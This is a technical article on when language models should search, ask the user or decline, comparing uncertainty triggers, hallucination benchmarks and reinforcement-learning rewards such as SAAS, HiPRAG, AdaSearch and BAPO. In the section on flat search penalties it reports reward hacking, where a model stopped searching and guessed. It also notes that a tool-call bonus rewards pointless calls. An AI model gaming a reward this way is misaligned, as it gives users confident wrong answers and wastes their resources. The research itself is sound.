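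A simple score also needs tuning. The researchers used labelled questions to train a small classifier that turned each score into a decision. When they trained it on one question set and tested it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the classifier became noticeably worse at judging what the model knew, and the system tended to search more often. The extra searches protect accuracy but reduce the savings.

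### Why a familiar name can mislead a model

All these methods measure uncertainty from the outside or combine internal numbers without interpreting them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced part of the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, and followed how some features strengthen or suppress others.

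"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates other features, which suppress the default and let the model answer. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It declines to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, because nothing suppresses the default. The researchers could make the model name a sport for Batkin too by artificially changing the activity of these features.

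The same mechanism can suppress the default refusal when the model knows the name but not the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal.

This matters most for obscure facts about well-known subjects. Aijaz and colleagues found that models often don't know such facts. A search trigger based on the subject's popularity would fail in the same way as the circuit. Token probabilities could still reveal the problem if the model spreads probability across several titles for the paper, but not if it strongly associates one wrong title with the name.

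Lindsey and colleagues studied refusals, so their work does not show that the same features control decisions to use a search tool. They also studied a single older model, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their examples are good evidence that such a circuit exists, but they do not show what share of wrong answers it causes.

### How often current models guess

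The company Artificial Analysis tests newer models on how they respond when they don't know a fact. Its test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers factual questions in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The company calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

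The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. People usually describe these wrong answers as guesses, but the measure cannot distinguish a guess from a mistake the model made with high confidence.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates come from the same version of the test. Figures from before October are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others that month.

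A high guessing rate does not always mean that a model gives many wrong answers, because the rate leaves out the questions it gets right. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures give approximate results for four models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
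| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has more of the answers in memory. It also has the best net score of any model. That score deducts one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty were more than about three points, Argon would score higher than Fable 5.2, despite having far fewer of the answers in memory.

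For a system that searches whenever the model declines to answer, the column of wrong answers matters most. With Argon, the system would search for about half of the questions and answer about 2% wrongly from memory. With Fable 5.2, it would search for fewer than a tenth and answer about 12% wrongly. Argon's behaviour is the better trigger if frequent searches are acceptable. A system using Fable 5.2 would need another signal, such as the model's token probabilities, to catch more of its errors.

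A low guessing rate does not prove good self-knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which judging by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's at high reasoning effort. Measuring self-knowledge also requires knowing how many of the declined questions the model could have answered. The rate depends partly on developers' choices, since they can train a model to decline more readily or teach it the limits of its knowledge. It can also change with the settings. Artificial Analysis now lists Carbon at 4% with medium reasoning effort.

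### Confidently out of date

The main objection to uncertainty-based triggers is that they cannot detect when a fact has changed since training. Triggers based on page views have the same problem. Suppose a country replaced its finance minister last month, and the model still gives the old minister's name a probability of 0.98. The uncertainty score is 0.02, which is below the 0.05 threshold used earlier, so the system would not look the name up. Twenty repeated answers would probably all give the same name, and if asked whether it needed help, the model would answer no.

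The triggers work better for entirely new facts. If a user asks who won last night's match, the model has no strong candidate, so its drafts will probably vary and start a search. The problem is greatest when a new fact replaces an old one, because the old one still looks certain. Lin and colleagues point out in their survey of uncertainty in agents that some uncertainty comes from the environment and cannot be estimated by examining the model.

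A system can make up for this by also considering how quickly a kind of fact changes and how long ago the model's training data ended. Suppose finance ministers serve five years on average, and the chance of a replacement is the same every month. Fourteen months after the model's cutoff, there is a 21% chance that someone else holds the post. If the model was 98% likely to be right at its cutoff, it is now about 77% likely to be right (0.98 × 0.79). With the points used for the expected-value rule, a search is worthwhile if it raises that chance above about 81%, which searching a government website easily would. A birth date doesn't change, so the same calculation leaves the model's confidence in it unchanged.

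A developer could have the system search if either the draft answer is uncertain or the fact is likely to have changed. The methods of Chen, Yao and their colleagues estimate the draft's uncertainty, while Google's threshold gate mainly estimated how likely the fact was to have changed. Using both checks requires today's date and a realistic training cutoff, which Pęzik and colleagues found can be well before the one the model's developer states.

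The system also needs to recognise which facts change. Some don't look changeable, such as the safety limit for lead in factory workers' blood. A classifier could learn that legal limits, medical guidelines and software instructions go out of date, but the system would then search for many that haven't changed.

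## How are models trained to decide when to search?

A developer can train a model to decide when to search, instead of adding a search trigger to a finished model. Most research on this uses reinforcement learning, so what the model learns about searching depends on what it is rewarded for.

### Why rewarding only the answer teaches constant searching

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a simple reward, which was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The prompt told the model that it could search any number of times if it found that it lacked some knowledge. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

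The best 7-billion-parameter version averaged 43.1% accuracy across seven question sets. Ordinary retrieval, with one search per question, scored 30.4%, and a model with similar training but no search tool scored 27.6%. Jin and colleagues had to exclude the retrieved passages from the training signal so that the model learned only from text it had written itself. Without this step, accuracy was 34.3%. The model searched more often as training progressed.

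The arithmetic of training helps explain why. Many of these systems use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. Lin and colleagues give the formula in their survey of search agents:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard question. The two that search are right and the two from memory are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes everything in the two successful attempts more likely, including the decision to search. On an easy question, all four attempts are right whether they search or not, so the rewards are equal, the advantages are all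 0, and the model learns nothing. The model therefore learns to search more from hard questions but never learns to search less from easy ones. The best version of Search-R1 used a related method that compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of a group average, but its reward also didn't favour skipping a search.

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a model's searches during training on outcome reward alone. By step 50, the model almost never answered without searching. The share of searches made after it already had enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%.

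### A score for the decision

Accuracy does not reveal this habit, so Lin and colleagues introduced a separate score for search decisions in *AdaSearch*. It treats "search not needed" as the positive class, meaning the one the score tries to detect. It combines two measures:

- **precision**: of the questions the model answered from memory, the share it got right
- **recall**: of the questions it could have answered correctly from memory, the share for which it did so
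- **decision score** = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Search-R1 searched on every question in this test, including the 27.6% it could have answered from memory, so its recall and decision score were both zero.

The score depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. If "search needed" were the positive class, always searching would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 72.4%, for a score of 84%. The published version also favours a model that never searches. Such a model would score roughly 40% by the formula, although the paper's table gives 27.6%, the same as its accuracy. A high decision score is therefore a good result only if accuracy does not fall. *AdaSearch* also reports balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of correct decisions in each class, averaged over the two classes. It is 50% both for a model that always searches and for one that never does.

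### Why a flat penalty fails

Deducting a fixed amount from a model's reward for every search can teach it not to search even when it doesn't know the answer. When Tang and colleagues tried this, the number of searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of outcome-only training, and training collapsed around step 250. They call this reward hacking, which means the model increased its reward in a way the developer did not intend.

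This failure happens because the model's chance of being right after a search starts low in training. The expected-value rule also subtracts a fixed penalty for every search, but it takes that chance as given. Suppose an untrained model can't answer a hard question from memory, and is right only 20% of the time after three searches. If a right answer earns 1 and each search has a penalty of 0.1, searching earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, while guessing earns 0, so the model learns to guess. With practice, it might be right 80% of the time after three searches and earn 0.5 on average, but it gets no more practice once it stops searching.

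A milder penalty avoids the collapse but still lowers accuracy. As a baseline for AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues trained models with a reward that deducted 0.05 per search, but only when the answer was right. They describe this as essentially the same idea as the reward in *R1-Searcher++* (2025), which was meant to reduce reliance on retrieval. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way answered an average of 33.2% of questions correctly, compared with 38.1% for the version that always searched. Only 36% of its answers from memory were right.

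GRPO can give even a small penalty for searching a large effect. If all four attempts at a question are right and two of them search once, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as for two right answers and two wrong ones. This strongly discourages the model from searching on that question, and it can also make the model search less on questions where it needs to.

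Another problem with a fixed rule is that the knowledge boundary moves as the model trains. In the SAAS experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A question correctly labeled as needing a search at the start of training can therefore be mislabeled by the end. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), which studies image generators that look things up, also defines the boundary as one that moves with training.

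When training helps a model answer more questions correctly from memory, much of the gain probably comes from better recall rather than new knowledge. In the AdaSearch tests, one 3-billion-parameter model answered 11.4% of questions correctly from memory when it had to reply at once, 19.1% when it reasoned first, and 23.1% after reinforcement learning without a search tool. Most of that increase came from reasoning before answering, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they fail to recall.

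### How SAAS tracks the boundary

SAAS replaces the flat penalty with one that depends on what the model can currently do. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts, four without a search tool and four with one. An attempt with the tool can search up to five times.
2. The system puts the question in one of three classes. If at least two of the four attempts without search are right, the class is "no search". If none of them is right but at least one attempt with search is, the class is "need search". Everything else is "undetermined", such as a question that no attempt answered correctly.
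3. Each attempt earns between 0 and 1 for how well the words of its answer match the reference.
4. If the answer is fully right, the system may deduct a penalty. For a "no search" question, every search counts. For a "need search" question, only searches beyond the smallest number in any successful attempt count. For an undetermined question, there is no penalty.

The system repeats the classification with the current model, so the classes change as the model does. Training has two stages. In the first, the reward depends only on the answer, which gives the model time to learn to search well. The second adds the penalties and starts when accuracy on a separate set of questions stops improving.

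The table shows the rewards for three attempts. It uses a penalty of 0.1 per search, twice the paper's 0.05, to make the differences easy to see. In the second and third rows, the successful attempt with the fewest searches made two.

| Attempt | Outcome reward only | Flat penalty on every search | SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No search" question, two searches, right | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Need search" question, three searches, right | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
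| "Need search" question, three searches, wrong | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The calculation for the second row is 1 − 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.9. The last row shows the main difference between SAAS and a flat penalty. A wrong guess without a search would earn 0 under all three rewards, so a flat penalty rewards a wrong guess more than a failed search, while SAAS gives both the same reward.

Tests on a 3-billion-parameter model support both parts of the design. The full method reached 45.8% accuracy with 1.13 searches per question. When Tang and colleagues applied the penalties from the start, the model searched only slightly less (0.95 searches per question), but accuracy fell to 40.9%. When they classified the questions only once, before training, accuracy was 42.8%.

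The classes are still rough, because they rest on only four attempts. A model that answers a question correctly from memory 40% of the time will get at least two of four attempts right about 52% of the time. SAAS would then penalise every search on that question, although searching might raise the model's chance of being right to 80%. The smallest number of searches also depends partly on luck. If one attempt happens to find the answer with its first query, SAAS penalises the others for needing a second, even if their first queries were just as sensible.

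### What SAAS saves and what it loses

The main comparison used seven sets of questions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. These are the averages for models with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Right answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 29.1% | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| GRPO with outcome reward only | 50.2% | 2.94 |

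SAAS used less than half as many searches as HiPRAG, a method that rewards individual steps, and a third as many as outcome-only training. Its accuracy was 1.1 points lower than HiPRAG's and 1.5 points lower than that of outcome-only training. HiPRAG did much better on Natural Questions (56.0% against 47.8%), and also beat SAAS on HotpotQA (57.3% against 53.6%) and MuSiQue (23.8% against 22.6%). SAAS tied with HiPRAG on TriviaQA and beat it by 0.6 to 2.4 points on the other three datasets.

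Nearly all of SAAS's drop in score relative to outcome-only training came from questions that require several facts. It was 4.0 points behind on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, but within a point on the other four datasets. Penalizing extra searches is riskiest on such questions, because a search that looks redundant may find the last fact needed.

Whether the extra searches are worthwhile depends on their price. At Anthropic's rate of one cent per search, the outcome-only model's extra searches would cost $1.97 per 100 questions and produce 1.5 more right answers, or about $1.31 per additional right answer. A law firm would readily pay that, but the operator of a free chatbot with millions of users might not. These figures leave out the delay and the cost of reading the results.

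SAAS also leaves a lot of over-searching. The 7-billion-parameter model still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory, compared with 100% for the outcome-only model. Redundant searches fell from 15.4% to 6.3% of all searches.

### Rewarding each step

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the step-by-step check from *Search Wisely*, a paper by the same research group, into a reward. The model writes its reasoning as separate steps, each with or without a search. During training, the model also has to answer the query from each search step from memory. If another model judges that answer equivalent to the one from the search, the step counts as over-searching. For a step without a search, another model checks the content, and an error counts as under-searching.

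An attempt earns 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for the correct format. If it has both, it also earns a bonus of 0.4 multiplied by the share of good steps. A right answer in the correct format with three good steps out of four earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. A wrong answer in the correct format earns only 0.2 however good its steps were, so the model can't gain reward by improving its searches at the expense of the answer.

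Switching off parts of the bonus gives the most useful result. These figures are for a 3-billion-parameter model. Over-searching is measured as a share of the steps with a search, and under-searching as a share of the steps without one.

| Steps that count towards the bonus | Right answers | Over-searching | Under-searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Search steps only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
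| Steps without a search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Discouraging only over-searching made the model search too little and slightly lowered its accuracy. Discouraging only under-searching brought most of the improvement but also caused a few more unnecessary searches. For these models, wrong answers from memory were a much bigger problem than unnecessary searches.

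Wu and colleagues emphasise that over-searching fell from more than 27% in earlier systems to 2.3% in their best model. But the same model trained without the bonus was already at 5.2%, so the bonus accounts for only a small part of that fall. The SAAS comparison found that HiPRAG searched on 100% of the questions the model could answer from memory. The 2.3% and 100% figures are hard to compare because one counts steps and the other counts questions, and the two papers test the model's memory in different ways. The results also differ on which system searches more often. With 3-billion-parameter models, HiPRAG searched less than Search-R1 in its own paper (1.75 times per question against 2.45) but more in the SAAS paper (1.89 against 1.47).

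HiPRAG's accuracy also differs, at 67.2% in Wu and colleagues' paper and 49.8% in the SAAS paper. Wu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, while the SAAS paper used an AI judge, so accuracy figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

### IKEA's two bonuses

IKEA, a method that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not classify questions or check steps. It uses one formula for every question, which Lin and colleagues reproduce in their comparison with AdaSearch. An attempt in the wrong format earns −1. Otherwise, the reward is:

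- **right answer**: 1 + 0.2 × (1 − searches made ÷ searches allowed)
- **wrong answer after searching**: 0.05
- **wrong answer without searching**: 0

With three searches allowed, a right answer gets a reward of 1.2 from memory, 1.13 after one search and 1.0 after three, which encourages the model to use fewer searches. Unlike the flat penalty, this scheme also gives a wrong answer slightly more reward after a search than from memory, which encourages the model to search when it doesn't know the answer.

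The formula can also encourage useless searches. Suppose one search doesn't change the model's chance of being right, p. Answering from memory earns 1.2p on average, and searching once earns 1.13p + 0.05 × (1 − p), so searching earns more whenever p is below about 43%. The formula is also the same for every question, so a model that needed two searches to find an answer earns less than one that made a lucky guess.

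Unlike the rewards described so far, the one in *BAPO* (2026) also gives the model credit for saying "I don't know" when none of its attempts at a question is right.

### Training the decision separately

AdaSearch trains the decision to search as a separate task, instead of using penalties and bonuses. In the first stage, the model practises answering each question both from memory and with a search tool, and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers then have the model attempt each training question repeatedly from memory, and label the question by the share of attempts it gets right, with a threshold of one half. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it knows enough to answer, states its conclusion, and receives a reward of 1 if the conclusion matches the label.

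In use, the model first gives its verdict, and the software then restarts it with a prompt either to answer from memory or to search. A wrong answer after a search can't teach the model to search less, because the reward for the verdict doesn't depend on how the search turned out. The labels also come after the first stage, by which point the model has done most of its learning, so the boundary should move less afterwards.

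The table compares the methods on the same 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. An answer had to match the reference exactly.

| Method | Right answers | Decision score | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Flat penalty on right answers | 33.2% | 47.3% | 36.1% | 76.8% | 69.7% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 47.7% | 45.0% | 53.4% | 70.3% |
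| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 54.0% | 45.1% | 68.8% | 76.3% |

AdaSearch made the best decisions about when to search and ran 34–38% fewer searches than Search-R1, but its accuracy was 2.1 points lower. With a Llama model of the same size, its accuracy was 39.0%, compared with 40.7% for Search-R1, and its decision score was 60.6%, compared with 2.1%.

But when AdaSearch chose to answer from memory, it was wrong more than half the time, as the precision column shows, though exact matching counts some acceptable answers as wrong. In many of these cases, a user would get a confident wrong answer, and a search would have corrected some of them. The decision score can hide these errors because it gives credit for using memory as well as for using it correctly.

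AdaSearch's lead over IKEA in accuracy is also too small to rely on. When Lin and colleagues repeated the test three times with some randomness in the answers, AdaSearch averaged 35.2% and IKEA 35.0%. AdaSearch's lead in decision score is clearer. The second stage may not need reinforcement learning. Training Qwen to copy the labels instead gave slightly higher accuracy (37.0%) and a slightly lower decision score (51.1%), but with Llama, copying was worse on both measures.

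In another test, AdaSearch decided to search on all of a set of questions that nobody can answer, while the model with the flat penalty did so on 43.3%. Searching counts as the right decision in this test because the model can't know the answer. But Xie and colleagues found that a search tool makes most models a little less likely to decline such questions, so a model with a perfect score could still give worse answers than it would without search.

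A practical advantage of AdaSearch is that a person can read the model's decision about whether to search. Two AI judges found that the model explicitly considered what it knew and reached a clear conclusion in 44–48% of AdaSearch's transcripts and about 7% of Search-R1's. In the rest of AdaSearch's transcripts, the model gave a decision but little usable reasoning for it.

### The case for always searching

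All these methods assume that a model should answer from memory when it can. *Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that small models should search even then. Small models know less than large ones, so they should search more, but the study found that they search less. On HotpotQA, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters searched 1.72 times per question, while one with 32 billion searched 3.02 times.

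A common way to improve a small model is distillation, or training it to imitate a larger one. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on successful transcripts from the 32-billion-parameter model, but its score for word overlap with the right answer rose only from 42.3% to 47.9%. The large model had often relied on its own memory, so the small one learned to state facts without looking them up, even though it hadn't memorized them. On 33 of 66 questions that only the large model answered correctly, the small model relied on false memories or discounted what it had retrieved.

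The researchers fixed this by changing the training examples. They told the large model to act as if it knew nothing about the world, and discarded transcripts in which it failed to search or used phrases such as "I remember". A small model trained on the remaining transcripts searched 2.47 times per question and scored 57.6%, close to the large model's 60.3%. Even with the extra searches, it took about 3 seconds per question, compared with 10 for the large model. On HotpotQA, the method gained 9.7 points over ordinary distillation and 15.3 over the untrained model. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 15.3 as the gain over ordinary distillation.

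Liu and colleagues then tested whether the small models could safely skip some searches. They trained a classifier to estimate from each model's internal states whether it could answer a query from memory, then had the model answer from memory when the classifier gave the highest confidence that it could. The table shows how many points each model lost on HotpotQA. The two small models had learned, through different forms of distillation, to search constantly.

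| Share of queries answered from memory | 32 billion parameters | 1.7 billion, first method | 1.7 billion, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 22.0 | 18.0 |

The large model could skip a tenth of its searches with almost no loss, but the small ones lost several points when they skipped a twentieth. This is good evidence against adding a confidence trigger to a small model that has learned always to search. It is weaker evidence that small models can't learn to search selectively, because both small models in the test had just been trained not to use their memory. SAAS halved the searches of a 3-billion-parameter model and lowered its score by only 0.7 points compared with outcome-only training. The difference in size may matter, but so may the practice SAAS gave the model in answering from memory.

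An always-search policy also makes the answer depend entirely on the sources. *Search, Do not Guess* prompts the model to trust what it retrieves, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real search results are often noisy or misleading. The trained models coped well with missing results. When a tenth of the results were replaced with failed searches, they lost about 2 points, while the untrained model lost about 12.

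### Rewarding extra searches

For hard research questions, stopping too early can be a bigger problem than searching too much. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for tasks in which a sensible query may fail because it uses a different spelling or name from the page that contains the answer. The model has to keep rewording its queries, so the reward includes a bonus for using its tools.

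A judge scores the answer from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies that score by 0.9. It then adds 0.5% of the result for each tool call, up to 15% at 30 calls. A fully right answer earns 0.945 after 10 calls and 1.035 after 30 or more, before any deductions for repetition or bad formatting. A completely wrong answer earns nothing, however many calls the model makes. The model can still increase its reward on a question it gets right by making pointless calls, up to the limit of 30.

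The trained model scored higher than the model it started from on three tests of web research, with 59.8% against 51.1% on XBench, 35.9% against 32.0% on WebWalkerQA, and 38.5% against 36.4% on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese test. However, Nong and colleagues also doubled the space for the model's working text and removed old search results from it, and they did not test the model without the bonus. Accuracy on XBench was only 22.8% with the smaller space and 49.6% when old results stayed in place.

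The bonus was probably not the main reason for the longer searches. The trained model averaged 54.9 tool calls per question, far beyond the 30 at which the bonus stops growing. A version that kept its old search results had the same bonus but averaged only 29.5 calls. The bonus also counts tool calls other than searches, such as opening a page or running a calculation.

### Which approach fits which task

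The opposing rewards suit different kinds of work. Selective methods such as SAAS and AdaSearch make sense for a general assistant that can answer many of its questions from memory and for which each search has a noticeable cost. The model must have learned enough for selective searching to be worthwhile, and the developer has to repeat the labelling whenever the model changes.

Always searching suits a small model with a trustworthy collection that is quick to search, such as one that answers staff questions from a company's manuals. An employee asking about the deadline for travel claims needs the company's own rule, and a model that never answers from memory can't substitute a typical one. Rewarding persistence suits research tasks in which the first few queries usually fail and the user is willing to wait. SAAS would suit these tasks poorly because it compares every attempt with the one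 that needed the fewest searches, and that attempt may just have found the right wording early by luck.

A product that handles all three kinds of work would need to identify the kind of each task before applying the right policy. The HiPRAG results suggest that a developer who can't tell which kind a task is should worry first about the model searching too little.

Most of this evidence comes from small open models answering questions about encyclopedia facts. Nearly all the trained models have between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters, probably far fewer than those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A larger model could answer more questions from memory, so selective searching should be more worthwhile, as the 32-billion-parameter model's results suggest.

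Facts also never go out of date in these training setups. Search-R1, HiPRAG, SAAS and AdaSearch were all trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the prompts in *Search, Do not Guess* tell the model to assume that the year is 2018. If a model recalls who held an office in 2018, its answer matches the reference, and a selective method rewards it for not searching. A deployed assistant with the same habit would give outdated answers, so a developer would have to add training questions whose answers have changed since the model's cutoff. The labels would then teach the model to search for such facts even when it is confident in the old answer.

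## When should a model ask the user or decline instead of searching?

If a user asks "What is the capital of Georgia?", a search will show that the country's capital is Tbilisi and the American state's is Atlanta, which most models can recall anyway. Searching can't settle which Georgia the user meant, because only the user knows that, so the model has to ask, guess or give both answers.

A model should search for facts that someone has published, ask for facts that only the user has, and decline when nobody has the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six kinds of question that a model should not answer outright from memory. The table gives an example of each and adds what a model with a search tool should do.

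| Kind of question | Example | Who has the missing information | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated memory | Who is the finance minister? | Public sources | Search |
| Missing context | My dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? | The user, who can weigh the dog | Ask |
| Unclear intent | What is the capital of Georgia? | The user | Ask, or give both answers |
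| Unknown answer | Who will win the 2050 World Cup? | Nobody | Decline |
| Subjective | Is city life better than country life? | Nobody, since it depends on the person | Explain the considerations |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | Nothing is missing | Correct the mistake |

AbstentionBench gives models no search tool and counts any response that avoids a definite answer, including a question to the user, as declining. Its scores therefore don't show whether a model can choose between searching, asking and declining.

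### Agents that search when they should ask

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that an agent can answer reliably only by asking the user. Each question describes an obscure answer using only the traits it shares with a popular one. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile at over 100 miles per hour while the other side tries to intercept it. Baseball seems to fit, but the intended answer is hornussen, a Swiss sport played with a puck and a long rod.

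GPT-4o simulated the user, and it had the distinguishing details but could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The agent had up to ten rounds, and in each it could search, ask or give its final answer. The table shows the share of correct answers with different tools, and the share when the agent received all the details at the start.

| Model | Memory only | Search only | Ask only | Search and ask | All details given |
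|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.6% | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 5.2% | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.9% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |

GPT-5 scored 13.7%, the best result among 17 models that could both search and ask. All four models in the table did better when they could only ask than when they could also search, probably because searching used up rounds they would otherwise have spent asking questions. Agents were instructed to identify all the missing information before answering, but GPT-5 asked a question in only 31% of its rounds, Claude Opus 4 in 11% and GLM-4.5 in 0.25%.

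Deng and colleagues then forced four models to ask a minimum number of questions on 50 of the 210 items. GPT-5 asked one or two questions per item when there was no minimum and got 14–20% right, depending on the maximum number of rounds. It got 40% right when it had to ask at least eight. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 4–8% to at most 18%. GPT-4o-mini, which already asked often, did not improve. Forcing a model to ask more helps only if it can come up with questions that distinguish between the possible answers.

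InteractComp makes guessing look worse than it is, because the popular answer is always wrong in its questions. Outside the test, most people whose description of a sport fits baseball mean baseball. Every item also requires the agent to ask the user a question, so the test can't detect agents that ask when they don't need to.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, each have several steps, only some of which are ambiguous. If the agent asks a relevant question at an ambiguous step, a simulated user supplies a clue. The table shows how often agents got past 146 ambiguous steps, depending on what they did.

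| What the agent did | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed directly | 58.3% | 66.7% | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 55.0% | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked | 97.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |

The agents chose what to do, so the rows cover different steps, and the steps that led to repeated searching may have been harder. Asking also succeeded partly because the researchers wrote each clue to resolve the ambiguity. But repeated searching clearly didn't replace the clue. Tao and colleagues suggest that these agents had often found several candidates and still didn't ask which one the user meant.

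Reminding models that the task might be ambiguous raised their average accuracy on whole tasks from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions with the reminder, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

Training can improve a model's decisions about when to ask more than a reminder does. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on conversations where it had to work out which object the user meant. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. After learning from examples of correct decisions, it asked in every ambiguous case and in no others. Real requests are less clear-cut than these test cases, and the choice is harder for a model that can also search.

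### Rewarding "I don't know"

When an answer exists but the agent can't find it, the agent should say so, but training that rewards only right answers doesn't reward it for doing so. *BAPO* tests a 7-billion-parameter model on a small set of questions before and after such training. The model's accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, while its "I don't know" responses fell from 19% to 4%.

Rewarding every "I don't know" would teach the model to give up, so BAPO restricts the reward:

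1. The model makes eight attempts at each question.
2. If any attempt is right, "I don't know" earns nothing. If none is right, each "I don't know" earns 0.5.
3. While the model is still learning to search, this reward stays off unless "I don't know" makes up less than 5% of responses.
4. When the model's score on a separate set of questions has not improved for five training steps, the reward comes on. It stays off for any question on which the eight attempts produced at least four different answers, since the model may still be working towards a solution.

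Suppose six attempts are wrong and two end in "I don't know". Without the extra reward, all eight earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. With the reward, GRPO gives the two "I don't know" attempts an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to say "I don't know" on similar questions.

The table compares BAPO with training on right answers alone. The results are averages over four sets of questions that require several facts. Both versions started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

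| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right, of those answered | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 51.7% | 48.3% | 0% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| BAPO | 50.5% | 35.9% | 13.6% | 57.8% | 56.7% |

Reliability is a weighted average of the share of answered questions the model gets right and the share of all questions it gets right. The second share gets more weight as the model declines more often, which penalises declining too readily. Reliability rose by 5.0 percentage points and accuracy fell by 1.1, which the paper reports as relative changes of 9.7% and 2.2%.

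BAPO avoided about 11 wrong answers for each right answer it lost. By the expected-value rule, this is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a tenth of the reward for a right one.

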